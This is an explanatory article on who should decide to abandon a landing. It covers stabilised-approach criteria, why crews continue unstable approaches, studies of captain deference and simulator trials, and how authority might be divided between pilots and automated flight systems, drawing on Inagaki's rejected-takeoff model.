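# Who decides to abandon a landing: dividing the decision between pilots and autonomous flight systems

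## What an abort-landing decision involves

An abort-landing decision is the choice to stop an approach or a landing and climb away. In this manoeuvre, called a go-around, the aircraft adds power, climbs, and then either tries again or diverts to another airport. On airliners, two pilots normally share the decision and the flying, and a controller on the ground can also tell them to go around. Equipment now does a growing part of the work. Some warning systems alert crews to an unstable approach, autopilots can fly the climb, and some small aircraft carry a system that can land the plane if the pilot collapses. However people and machines divide the decision, they have only the last minute or so of the flight to make it.

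### From a thousand feet to the runway

An airliner landing in cloud usually follows an instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams sent from near the runway. One beam, the localizer, marks the runway's centreline, and the other, the glide path, marks a slope of about three degrees. On the way down the crew slow the aircraft, lower the wheels and extend the flaps, so that the last part of the descent needs only small corrections. Pilots call an approach stabilised if speed, path, descent rate and configuration (the position of wheels, flaps and speed brakes) are within set limits by a set height. In 2000 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, recommended a height of 1,000 feet above the airport in instrument conditions, such as cloud, and 500 feet in clear weather.

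*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Foundation, proposed replacing the single height with three gates, subject to an operational trial. By 1,000 feet the crew should have selected the landing configuration. By 500 feet the aircraft should be fully stable: within one "dot" of each beam on the cockpit display, at its reference landing speed or up to 10 knots faster, with steady thrust, and sinking no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. A crew that misses either of these gates may continue if it can still meet the next one. If the aircraft is unstable at or below 300 feet, the crew must go around without hesitation.

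Whether a fast aircraft can slow down enough to be stable by 500 feet is partly a matter of calculation. In the report's example, an aircraft with its wheels and landing flaps out loses about 15 knots per nautical mile and covers about 1.67 miles between 1,000 and 500 feet, so it can lose about 25 knots. If its final approach speed should be 140 knots, it can pass 1,000 feet at 165 and still be stable at 500. At 185 it would reach 500 feet about 20 knots too fast, and the crew could know this roughly 40 seconds in advance.

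The next decision point is decision height, typically 200 feet on a basic ILS approach, where the crew must go around unless they have the required view of the runway. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Takeoff and landing under IFR* (instrument flight rules) sets three conditions for continuing. The aircraft must be in a position to land with a normal descent and normal manoeuvres, the visibility must be at least the published minimum, and the pilot must clearly see at least one of ten listed references, such as the runway threshold or the runway lights. Approach lights alone are enough only down to 100 feet, unless the pilot can also see certain red bars within them. The three conditions apply until touchdown, and the pilot must go around immediately if any of them is no longer met. Approaches in thick fog have their own visual requirements, and some use an alert height, which concerns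 equipment failures, instead of a decision height.

In the last few tens of feet, the pilot or an automatic landing system raises the nose to slow the descent. This is called the flare, and the throttles normally close during it. A go-around is still possible at this point, but the aircraft keeps sinking while the nose comes up and the engines build thrust. In its leaflet *Go-Around, Missed Approach, and Balked Landings* (2025), the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) tells pilots who start a go-around below 50 feet to be prepared for the wheels to touch the runway.

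### How much time there is

At 140 knots over the ground, an aircraft covers 140 × 6,076 ÷ 60, or about 14,180 feet a minute. On a three-degree slope, it descends at tan 3° (0.0524) times that speed, or about 740 feet a minute. Blajev and Curtis use a rounder rule of 300 feet per nautical mile and get 700. Dividing the height in feet by 740 gives the minutes left to the runway, ignoring the flare, which slightly lengthens the last few seconds.

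| Height above runway | Time left | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 81 s | Landing configuration selected |
| 500 ft | 40 s | Aircraft fully stable |
| 300 ft | 24 s | Proposed limit for an unstable approach |
| 200 ft | 16 s | Typical decision height on a basic ILS approach |
| 100 ft | 8 s | Approach lights alone no longer suffice |
| 50 ft | 4 s | Wheels may touch during a go-around |

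Only part of this time is available for deciding, because somebody has to notice the problem and say so, the pilot at the controls has to react, and a jet engine near idle needs several seconds to reach full thrust. At 100 feet, the crew has almost no time for discussion.

### Reasons and names for going around

IFALPA lists the common triggers as weather below the permitted minimum, a controller's instruction, an occupied runway and an unstable approach. It also mentions wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) and loss of reliable navigation. Different parties may notice the problem first. A controller may know about a vehicle on the runway that the crew cannot see. Excess speed shows on instruments, which a computer can check as easily as a pilot can. Under the rule on decision height, the pilot judges by eye whether the runway is distinctly visible through snow.

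System failures are less clear-cut. According to *Missed Approach*, an article in the online aviation-safety library SKYbrary, the crew will often continue and land when an emergency develops late in the approach, because the runway is so close. But if the fault is in the flaps or landing gear, going around gives the crew time to work through the checklists before a second attempt, or to choose a more suitable airport.

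The terms for abandoning a landing overlap. Keke Napep (2016), in *Balked landing/missed approach*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes definitions from Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator: a go-around is the transition from an approach to a stabilised climb, and a missed approach is the flight path the aircraft then follows, typically a published route. Most missed approaches start at or before decision height. One that starts later reverses the crew's decision to land, and pilots call it a rejected or balked (British "baulked") landing. *Rejected Landings*, a guidance article, notes that neither term has a formal definition and includes cases in which the wheels have touched, whereas *Baulked Landing* defines a rejected landing as typically beginning before touchdown.

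Surveyors check the climb path for obstacles starting from the published missed approach point, so an aircraft that starts its climb lower and further along has less margin over hills and masts. IFALPA therefore urges crews in that position to climb without delay.

### After touchdown

A pilot who has doubts about a landing while still in the air is generally safer going around, but once the aircraft is braking on the runway, trying to take off again can be the most dangerous option.

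In July 2008 the crew of a Hawker business jet tried to go around more than 17 seconds after touching down on a 5,500-foot runway at Owatonna, Minnesota, and crashed. Two pilots and six passengers died. *Committed-to-Stop Point on Landings*, a 2017 notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cites the accident investigators' conclusion that staying on the ground and accepting a possible overrun would most likely have prevented the accident or made it less severe. The investigators wanted aircraft manuals to include a fixed committed-to-stop point beyond which no crew would attempt a go-around. The FAA found that too many factors vary for a single point, so it asked operators to set their own, for example the deployment of reverse thrust or spoilers, a minimum speed such as 80 knots, or a given length of runway remaining.

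The last moment at which a pilot can safely abandon a landing varies widely in simulations by Nihad Daidzic, an aviation professor. *Point of No Return* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports his results for a typical business jet on a runway so wet that the tyres ride on water. The jet has its nose wheel down 1,500 feet past the threshold at 120 knots, with 4,000 feet of runway left. With reverse thrust, it could slow to 77 knots over about 11 seconds and in theory still take off again. Without reverse thrust, the pilot has 14 seconds, but the lowest safe speed rises to 107 knots because the jet uses more runway while slowing down. If the jet touches down fast and too far along the runway, and uses maximum reverse thrust, the pilot has less than 3 seconds.

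The reverse-thrust figures are physical limits, and crews should not plan on them. IFALPA tells pilots never to start a go-around after deploying reverse thrust, and never to accept an instruction to do so, because the reverser doors may fail to close and leave the aircraft uncontrollable. Daidzic also noted that pilots have great difficulty judging deceleration without an instrument for it. Aircraft sensors can measure deceleration directly, so a machine has an obvious advantage in this part of the decision.

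### Two pilots and one commander

Airline crews divide the work between the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path, and the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments, talks to controllers, moves the flaps and landing gear on request and calls out anything that departs from the plan. The captain and first officer can each take either role, and they commonly alternate between flights.

*Working as One* (Kemény and Popp, 2019), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes how two pilots divide the work in an unexpected go-around. The pilots can see the runway when a controller withdraws their landing clearance, then orders an immediate turn and a lower altitude than the published route prescribes. The pilot flying calls for go-around flaps and waits to hear that the aircraft is climbing. Meanwhile, the pilot monitoring has to read back the new instructions, enter the new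 heading and altitude into the autopilot panel and confirm the climb.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes one person, normally the captain, directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, that person may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks.

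The captain can therefore have the final say while the first officer is flying. That arrangement failed in 2007 on an Embraer airliner landing in snow, an accident described in EASA's *Go-Around Callout and Immediate Response* (2010), a bulletin in which the European Union's aviation regulator endorsed an FAA alert. The captain, who was monitoring, reported the approach lights at about 190 feet and the runway lights about four seconds later. At 80 feet, about six seconds before touchdown at the descent rate worked out above, he could not see the end of the runway and called for a go-around. The first officer replied that he could see it and continued the landing. The aircraft ran off the far end of the runway.

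The airline's crew resource management (CRM) training had not covered this. CRM is how crews are trained to share information, cross-check and settle decisions, and much of it encourages pilots to speak up and reach agreement. Under the FAA alert, the go-around call is an exception because either pilot may make it, and the pilot flying responds by going around at once, without debate. IFALPA puts the ultimate decision with the pilot in command but wants every crew member to feel free to call for a go-around. In practice, one pilot's doubt is then enough to abandon a landing. The rule saves time, and it only makes sense if an unnecessary go-around does little harm compared with a bad landing.

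### The risks of the go-around itself

A go-around usually causes few problems, though it is rare enough to surprise crews. In a survey by Blajev and Curtis, pilots reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. The figure relies on pilots' own reports, and "potentially hazardous" covers far more than near-accidents. The reports were still part of the reason for dropping the compulsory go-around at the upper gates, because sending an aircraft round from a low-risk approach can increase the overall risk.

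*Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-around (ASAGA)*, a study by the French accident investigators, the BEA, examined 16 accidents and incidents in detail and tested crews in a simulator with eye tracking. An airliner at the end of a flight is light, so full thrust accelerates it hard. When the pilot flying has no view outside, the inner ear can register that acceleration as a nose pitched too high, leading the pilot to push the nose down. The pilot monitoring, who should catch the error, has the heavier workload at that moment. Crews also selected the wrong autopilot mode or missed a mode change on the display. Collisions and near-collisions with the ground generally happened less than a minute after the go-around began. Aviation Week reports that the BEA counted at least 25 accidents or serious incidents from 1985 to 2010, with 954 deaths.

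CRM had mostly worked normally in these crews until the go-around started. The BEA concluded that the breakdown in CRM is an ordinary consequence of surprise, overload and time pressure, and that the crews should not be held solely responsible. It asked for changes to aircraft certification as well as to training.

### Four functions to divide

Researchers who study automation often split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can assign each function separately to a human or a machine. On many airliners, an automatic voice already calls out 1,000 and 500 feet, which is an example of acquiring information. A pilot or an alerting system can then analyse the approach by comparing speed and descent rate with the limits. The crew normally chooses whether to go around, and a pilot or the autopilot carries out the manoeuvre.

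The split also helps to locate failures. On the Embraer, the captain chose correctly, but the pilot at the controls did not act on that choice. In the go-arounds that the BEA studied, the problem was execution. A better alert would have done little to help in either case.

Handing a function to a machine also raises the question of who answers for the result. Under the US rule, responsibility and final authority rest with the pilot in command. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, distinguishes authority (the power to give orders or decide), responsibility (the duty to carry a task through) and accountability (having to answer for what was done). They write that automation today has limited authority over fairly simple tasks, and that in many cases the pilot flying can take that authority back in flight.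 They expect that machines could one day assume all the duties of the pilot flying. The pilot in command's role is harder to transfer, especially the power to break a rule in an emergency. The paper leaves open whether the pilot in command could exercise that power by configuring the system before the flight.

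## Why crews continue landings they should abandon

Airline procedures generally require a go-around from an unstable approach, but the usual estimate is that crews continue the landing 97% of the time. People will compare any autonomous system that makes this decision with those crews, and the comparison depends on what the estimate counts and why the pilots continued.

### Where the 97% figure comes from

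The figure has no single original study. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) took it from James Burin's review of the year, presented at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar in November 2011. Blajev and Curtis give a range of 95 to 97% and credit two other analysts as well as Burin. Curtis's slides on the same project, *Go Around Decision Making*, list three data sources that nearly agree. Crews went around from 3% of unstable approaches in an Airbus study, 4% in line operations safety audits (for which observers ride in the cockpit), and 3% in ASIAS, an FAA programme that pools airlines' safety data.

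Of every 1,000 approaches, 35 to 40 are unstable, according to Blajev and Curtis, and crews go around from about one of those.

These counts leave out many approaches that break airline policy slightly. Most policies require a go-around if the aircraft exceeds even one limit, but airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their flight-data software flags an approach only when it exceeds more than one, and the FAA programme's definition requires more than two. Crews probably continue most of the approaches with slight violations too, in which case compliance with the policy is below 3%.

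The most detailed recent figures come from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), the final report of a US group of airlines, unions, manufacturers and the FAA. The group combined flight recordings with pilots' and controllers' reports from 2015 to 2018. It found that 97% of approaches were stable (this is not the 97% cited earlier). Crews went around from 3% of the unstable approaches and from 16% of those it classed as egregious. The team's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) puts these rates at under 5% and 18%, after a recent upward trend. That document was written in December 2022, and 2024 is the date of a revised deadline.

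In August 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority issued a safety notice, *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), because its data showed an increase in such landings, but the notice gives no compliance rate. AIN's column *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), published the same month, still uses a figure of 95 to 97% and attributes it to historical FAA data. The best-documented rates therefore describe flights from before 2019.

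Compliance also differs greatly between airlines, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team could not explain why. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their compliance was close to 100%. If they are right, the low average compliance reflects how airlines train and manage their pilots at least as much as any fixed limit of human judgement.

### What pilots say about their decisions

For the Foundation's project, the Presage Group, a research firm, asked 2,340 pilots to recall an unstable approach in detail. In the past five years, some had only landed from unstable approaches, some had only gone around, and some had done both. The researchers randomly chose whether pilots who had done both would describe a landing or a go-around, so differences between their answers should reflect the situation more than the type of pilot. Most of the comparisons below come from this group.

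Pilots who landed remembered having a weaker grasp of the situation. On a six-point scale, they scored 3.28 for knowing what their instruments showed, against 4.36 for pilots who went around. They scored 2.36 against 4.20 when asked whether the instability was risky or unmanageable. Curtis reports that a statistical model given only the psychological answers classified 86% of the decisions correctly. A model given the aircraft's actual deviations classified 60% correctly, not much better than guessing.

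However, these are memories, and a pilot who landed without trouble may remember the approach as less risky because it ended well. Smith and colleagues looked for this kind of rationalisation by comparing the events pilots recalled with the reasons they gave, and found little. But the same pilots gave both sets of answers after the event, so the check is weak.

An older explanation is that crews are committed to their original plan. Blajev and Curtis report that a Foundation task force in the 1990s found "press-on-itis", meaning that the crew continued when conditions suggested otherwise, in 42% of the 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents it examined. Crews had started a go-around in only 17%. In the survey, pilots who landed had been less prepared for a go-around, and fewer than half (46%) recalled discussing one. On average, they reported making their decision at about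 840 feet, more than a minute from the runway at typical jet speeds, so a shortage of time is a poor explanation for most of them.

A prompt from a colleague may help a crew abandon a landing they are committed to. Among pilots who went around, 56% recalled somebody urging the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. The prompt may have changed the decision, or the situation may have been so obviously bad that somebody spoke up and the crew would have gone around anyway.

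Going around also takes time, burns fuel and adds work at the end of a flight. Pilots who landed reported that these factors had little influence on them. On a scale where 4 meant a strong influence, they rated commercial pressure at 1.60 and their reluctance to deal with the demands of a go-around at 1.63. Both ratings were slightly higher than those from pilots who went around, but the two groups were equally confident in flying the manoeuvre. Some pilots may not admit to such motives even in an anonymous survey.

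Pilots, meanwhile, seemed to face no consequences for landing. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that pilots told researchers they would get no feedback either way if they ignored the policy. More than half of the managers in a companion survey did not know their own airline's compliance rate. Only 128 managers gave usable answers, and those who took part were probably more interested in the subject than most. Smith and colleagues call the result "normalization of deviance," in which a breach that nobody corrects, and that usually ends well, becomes ordinary practice.

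Many pilots also think the limits are too strict. In a separate part of the survey, 1,754 pilots said how large a deviation would make them personally go around. More than 80% would not go around if they were 10 knots above the reference landing speed at 1,000 feet, and nearly one in five still would not at 50 feet. They were less tolerant of errors in the flight path. Between 30% and 40% would accept being more than one dot off at 1,000 feet, but only 10% would at 500 feet. Their tolerance of extra speed at 1,000 feet is reasonable, since a jet that is slightly fast there can still slow down by 500 feet, but this does not justify continuing when the jet is still fast at 50 feet.

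### The captain's influence

Eve Fabre, a researcher at the French aerospace university ISAE-Supaero, tested whether pilots defer to a captain. Her participants were student pilots near the end of their training, with no airline experience. Each first decided alone whether to land or go around in situations rated as safe, moderately risky, highly risky or extremely risky. They then met a uniformed Air France A380 captain who was secretly working with the researchers. He told them an invented story about landing successfully in strong wind while flying slightly too fast, then left the room.

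In the second part, the participants acted as first officers. They chose privately, learned the captain's choice, and then gave him their final decision. The captain chose to go around in the extremely risky situations and to land in all the others.

When participants were alone, they chose to land in 57% of the moderately risky situations and 34% of the highly risky ones. Their likelihood of landing rose by 19% and 15% respectively when they were with the captain. Fabre does not specify whether these increases are in percentage points, but if they are, the rates rose to about 76% and 49%.

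The two increases seem to have different causes. In moderately risky situations, participants were more willing to land even before they knew the captain's choice, which Fabre attributes to a wish to impress him. In highly risky situations, the increase appeared only after they learned his choice. Participants who saw him as more authoritative were also more likely to follow him, which would fit a fear of opposing him. His influence could also prevent a bad landing. In extremely risky situations, participants chose to land 30% of the time when deciding alone, but only 8% of the time once they knew he wanted to go around.

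Fabre does not state how many students took part. The students always made their solo decisions first, so practice may account for some of the change. The captain's rank and his story about taking a risk were also presented together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Experienced first officers may be harder to sway than the students. In the Foundation's survey, pilots who landed reported somewhat more pressure from colleagues than pilots who went around, but they were just as willing to challenge other crew members. Deference probably makes some crews continue, but an effect of this size could not produce a 97% continuation rate by itself, especially as captains often make the decision themselves.

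### Testing a simpler rule

If pilots ignore limits that they find unrealistic, a looser and simpler rule might work better. *Pilot Evaluation of Proposed Go-Around Criteria for Transport Category Aircraft*, a 2018 FAA and NASA study by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, tested one that used the 300-foot limit the Foundation had proposed. At that height, the aircraft had to be between its target speed and 10 knots above it, and less than one dot from each ILS beam, with no terrain warning sounding. Crews were to go around if any of these conditions was not met or if either pilot felt uncomfortable.

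Twelve airline crews (24 pilots) took part, half in a Boeing 737-800 simulator and half in an Airbus A330-200 simulator. They flew by hand to a wet 7,500-foot runway with a 10-knot tailwind. Every approach was stable at 1,000 feet. In most runs, the simulator then disturbed the aircraft below 500 feet with a burst of headwind, a push to one side, or a two-second freeze in altitude that left it above the glide path. The researchers chose disturbances that a pilot had a reasonable chance of correcting by 300 feet.

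The 768 approaches produced 416 go-arounds and 352 landings. More than half of the go-arounds began above 300 feet, before the rule required a decision. The published counts add up to roughly 190 approaches outside the limits at 300 feet. Crews landed from 84 of these, more than two in five, even with the criteria on a laminated card and a rule they had just been taught. Compliance was far better than 3%, but these pilots also did not have to worry about fuel or a schedule.

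Crews mostly continued because they did not realise the approach was unstable. After each landing, both pilots reported whether the aircraft had met the criteria for a stable approach. Of 90 reports about landings that were unstable at 300 feet, 73 described the approach as stable. Many of the deviations were small. Most of the speed violations in the 737 were only 1 or 2 knots, well within the fluctuations caused by moderate turbulence. In the A330, pilots were more often too high on the glide path, possibly because they followed the guidance lights beside the runway, which did not match the ILS beam exactly.

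The unstable approaches did not lead to clearly worse touchdowns. The median descent rate at touchdown was 4.4 feet per second after an unstable approach and 4.2 after a stable one. This is weak evidence that the violations were harmless, because the crews chose which approaches to land from. Crews in an earlier phase of the research could not go around, which avoided this problem. In that phase, instability at 300 feet had about the same effect on touchdown as instability at 500 feet, while instability at 100 feet made touchdowns significantly worse.

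Pilots disagreed about the simpler rule. Ten of the 24 found it unacceptable, and five of those thought 300 feet was too low. Eleven preferred it to their own airline's policy and eleven did not. Six pilots went around every time the simulator disturbed their speed, while others sometimes landed. Campbell and colleagues concluded that acceptance depends heavily on a pilot's tolerance for risk and that the rule should perhaps permit momentary deviations. They acknowledged that the artificial disturbances may have made some pilots go around more readily than they would on real flights.

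### When continuing may be safer

Most unstable approaches that crews continue end in an uneventful landing. The Civil Aviation Authority considers this part of the danger, because crews and airlines can take a good outcome as proof that the margin was adequate. In its data for 2024 and 2025, continuing an unstable approach made an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. These events were mostly hard landings, deep landings (touching down too far along the runway) and tail strikes.

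That is a large difference, but the notice does not include the underlying rates. Part of the difference may come from conditions such as gusts, which can destabilise an approach and cause a hard landing. More importantly, the figure does not compare landing from an unstable approach with going around, which is the choice the pilot faces.

Advocates of stricter compliance often claim that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents. Curtis gets this figure by multiplying the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of those that a go-around could have prevented (83%). But Blajev and Curtis also give 83% as the preventable share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. Excursions are about a third of all accidents, so the result would then be about 27%. Both estimates rely on hindsight and leave out any accidents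 that the additional go-arounds would cause.

Abandoning a landing carries risks of its own. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 go-arounds from published accident and incident reports and classed 18 as high risk and 25 as moderate risk. The sample was not random, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are. In US data, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team found more exceedances when a go-around began somewhere other than the published missed approach point. Crews brief the published procedure, but controllers rarely, if ever, tell them to fly it. Instead, controllers give them new headings and altitudes just as the workload peaks.

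According to a slide presentation described by Code7700, a website for pilots, most landing accidents are not fatal, but most of those in which the crew attempted a late go-around were. Crews who try to go around at the last moment are often in serious trouble already, so the manoeuvre itself may not explain all of the difference. Even so, the comparison is a reason to decide early.

Pilots may also know something that the rule ignores. Duchevet, Granger and colleagues (2020) point to air traffic control, remaining fuel and weather in their proposal for a digital assistant, *Toward a Non Stabilized Approach assistant based on human expertise*. The Civil Aviation Authority lets the captain continue if a specific hazard, such as a system fault, makes the go-around riskier, but busy airspace alone is not normally enough reason.

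Such reasons probably explain few continued landings. Pilots who landed rated fuel's influence at only 1.38 out of 4. Pilots do respond to conditions, since wind shear and contaminated runways were more common in the approaches they abandoned. US crews also go around more often from egregious approaches than from other unstable ones, but they still land from more than four in five of the egregious ones. A special hazard probably didn't justify most of those landings.

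### What a strict machine would change

If a machine ordered a go-around from every approach that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team counts as unstable, total go-arounds would rise about eightfold, from roughly four to 33 per 1,000 approaches. About 30 in every 1,000 approaches are unstable, and crews now go around from about one of them. The team also found that pilots initiate 70% of all go-arounds, and that roughly a third of those are due to unstable approaches. Unstable approaches therefore account for about 23% of all go-arounds, which implies the current total of about four. If one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, as pilots report, such outcomes would rise from about 0.4 to 3.3 per 1,000 approaches.

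This assumes that crews fly as they do now. If they knew that the machine would not let them continue, many would slow down earlier. Curtis told AIN (2017) that one operator that worked on the Foundation's recommendations had cut its go-around exposure by 90% and had fewer unstable approaches at 500 feet. But a machine that enforced a typical airline policy, which requires a go-around for any single exceedance, would intervene in more than 30 approaches per 1,000.

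A machine would have clear advantages in noticing deviations, because it can compare speed and flight path with the limits continuously and is unaffected by concern for the captain's opinion. Blajev and Curtis thought that automated alerts could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions. But a machine with no tolerance would also have rejected the 737 approaches that were 1 or 2 knots fast. Its designers would have to decide how large a deviation to allow and for how long, and which measure of the glide path to use. The machine would also need information about hazards such as a system fault, or would have to let a pilot who knows about them act on them.

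Such a machine could easily comply perfectly, but that would not show that it was safer than a crew. A fair comparison would measure the total harm from landings and go-arounds together, which none of these studies did. A strict check at 300 feet would also miss some bad landings. In the Foundation's study of runway excursions, just over half followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing. To prevent those, the machine would have to keep monitoring all the way to the runway, where a go-around is hardest to fly.

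## How to decide whether the pilot or the machine should have authority

A machine that enforced the go-around rules would prevent some bad landings that crews now continue, but it would also order unnecessary go-arounds. Whether the benefit outweighs the drawback depends on how much time is left before touchdown. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for this kind of decision about how to divide a system's tasks between people and machines.

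### Ways of allocating a task

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter by a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes three traditional strategies for dividing tasks between people and machines. One is to give each task to whichever does it better. The best-known guide is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951. According to the list, people are better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines are better at responding quickly, doing repetitive work and doing many things at once. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, objected that designers can only use the list if they have performance data for the particular task, and mostly they don't. Go-arounds are one of the tasks for which they lack this data.

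Designers can also automate everything that technology allows and leave people the rest. Pilots would then handle only the go-arounds that designers could not automate, and would get little practice on easier ones. Another option is to automate a task only when a machine costs less than a person. An airline might then leave the decision with its pilots simply because they are already on board.

All three strategies assign a task permanently to one party. Inagaki objects that the party better suited to the task can change during a single flight, because people tire and sometimes run out of time. Adaptive allocation therefore adds a rule for moving the task between them. He calls this trading of control, or trading of authority. He uses "sharing" for cases where both parties work on the task at once, as when power steering adds to a driver's effort.

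The rule needs a trigger. This can be an event, such as passing a set height while still too fast; a measurement of the pilot's workload, for example from heart rate; or a model that predicts when the pilot will be overloaded. Events are the easiest to build in, but they show little about how a particular pilot is coping. Performance measurements may reveal a problem only after the pilot needed help, which is a serious drawback when the whole decision takes seconds.

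Either the human or the computer could start the handover, and the laboratory results Inagaki cites are mixed on which works better. In one experiment, people managed their tasks more efficiently when they chose for themselves whether to hand one over. In another, having the computer start the handover worked better when workload could rise abruptly. Tired participants were also less likely to switch the automation on when they were supposed to. A late go-around comes suddenly, often at the end of a long flight, so the last two results seem more relevant to it.

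Sheridan's ten-level scale describes how much say the human keeps. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. Inagaki and his colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces its action and then carries it out, without allowing a veto. They meant this for emergencies in which the computer must act but acting without warning would confuse the operator. Close to the runway, a veto period could use up the time needed for the go-around.

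### Inagaki's model of the aborted takeoff

Inagaki's argument for trading authority between pilot and machine concerns an engine failure during the takeoff run, which leaves even less time to decide than most late go-arounds. The pilot has 1 or 2 seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide whether to stop, and close the throttles.

The standard rule for abandoning a takeoff uses a speed called V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still stay on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue on its remaining engines and reach 35 feet by the runway's end. The pilot should stop below V1 and continue at or above it.

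Pilots sometimes abort a takeoff too late, after passing V1. Inagaki quotes undated statistics in his chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). Pilots aborted one takeoff in 3,000, and one in 1,000 of those aborted takeoffs ended in an overrun. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot began to stop at a speed above V1.

Inagaki (2005), *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, gives the fullest summary of the model. In the model, the engine alert can be false. The pilot may judge the alert to be correct, judge it to be false, or hesitate, and each judgement may be wrong. A hesitating pilot follows either a trustful policy, assuming that the engine has failed, or a distrustful policy, assuming that it is working. The model also includes the time pilots take to react.

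Mistakes have three kinds of cost. A pilot who wrongly continues has to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. A pilot who wrongly stops has aborted a takeoff for nothing, and one who stops too late overruns the runway. For each possible decision-maker, the model multiplies the cost of every outcome by its probability, given that an alert has sounded, and adds up the results. This gives an expected loss for a trustful pilot, a distrustful pilot and an automated system. Their order depends on when the alert comes:

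| When the alert comes | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot ≤ machine | Pilot |
| Near V1, where a pilot who does not hesitate can still start to stop in time | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; machine can fall anywhere | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, where only the machine can start to stop in time | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; machine can fall anywhere | Depends on the situation |
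| Almost at V1, where neither can start to stop in time | Machine ≤ distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot | Machine |

Far below V1, a slow reaction does little damage, and a pilot may recognise a false alert that would make a machine stop unnecessarily. When the engine fails before V1 but too late for the aircraft to stop safely, the correct action is always to continue. The machine does so, but a pilot may not realise that it is too late to stop, because the failure came before V1. In this case, the machine has authority only to continue the takeoff. Inagaki thought that no pilot would accept a machine that stopped the aircraft while the pilot was trying to take off.

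From this, Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The conclusion follows, because one situation favouring each party is enough to rule out both fixed arrangements. But the inequalities do not show how large the advantage is, and in the two middle cases they do not determine who should decide. The listed assumptions also allow for a wrong engine alert but not for an error in the machine's estimate of whether the aircraft can still stop. If that estimate were unreliable, the machine's advantage in the last case could disappear.

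### A display that says "Go" or "Abort"

Part of the pilot's difficulty is that an "Engine failure" warning does not specify what to do. The pilot must stop below V1 and continue above it, and has little time to work out which applies. In Inagaki's model, a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" makes all three expected losses equal in the last case, so the pilot could keep authority there without increasing the expected loss. The better display does not settle who should have authority when only the machine can react before V1, because the pilot still needs time to respond.

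In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a "Go" or "Abort" message was more effective than the usual engine-failure caution. They also pointed out that "Abort" can be right at one moment and dangerous a second later, and that a pilot who sees the message change may trust it less. They proposed a display showing how long the advice remained valid.

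A related experiment in a simulator of a twin-engine aircraft compared giving the human full authority with letting the computer take over and continue the takeoff if it determined that the human could not begin to stop before V1. A clearer message helped participants decide correctly, but some still overran the runway when they had full authority, while none did when the computer could take over.

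Inagaki's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the number of overruns. The second result also nearly follows from the experiment's design, since a computer that prevents late stops will prevent the overruns they cause. That explicit advice did not prevent every overrun is more informative. Other researchers have tested displays with more information. FlightGlobal reports that participants in simulator trials at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR did best with a takeoff monitor that predicted whether the aircraft could still stop and whether it could continue after an engine failure.

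Inagaki also found a drawback to giving a machine authority in an experiment with a simulated heating plant. Thirty computing students controlled the plant, whose pipes could leak or burst, and received warnings that were correct 70%, 90% or 100% of the time. There were far fewer accidents when the computer could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. But based on the results for needless shutdowns, he concluded that people should stay in control to avoid them. When leaks were small and warnings were reliable, people also lost less fluid than the computer did. A needless shutdown is like a needless go-around in that both are usually safe but have downsides.

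### What carries over to landing

The general conclusion probably applies to landing, because both decisions involve information that may be wrong, a pilot who may hesitate and a delay that becomes more dangerous by the second. Naming the action should help here too, because a pilot who is told "unstable" rather than "go around" still has to work out what to do.

The order of losses in the table does not carry over to landing. On takeoff, V1 is a fixed speed beyond which stopping is unsafe, which gives the designer an obvious point for transferring authority. An approach has no equivalent point before touchdown. A crew can go around at 1,000 feet or at 20 feet, and the risk increases gradually as the aircraft descends. Limits such as 300 feet are set by policy, so the designer would have to choose the transfer point and justify it.

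A pilot who hesitates during the takeoff run and does nothing continues the takeoff, which is often the better choice close to V1. This is why the distrustful policy, which Inagaki compares to "go-mindedness", does well in his model. A pilot who hesitates on an unsafe approach also continues, but this leads to the landing the rules are meant to prevent.

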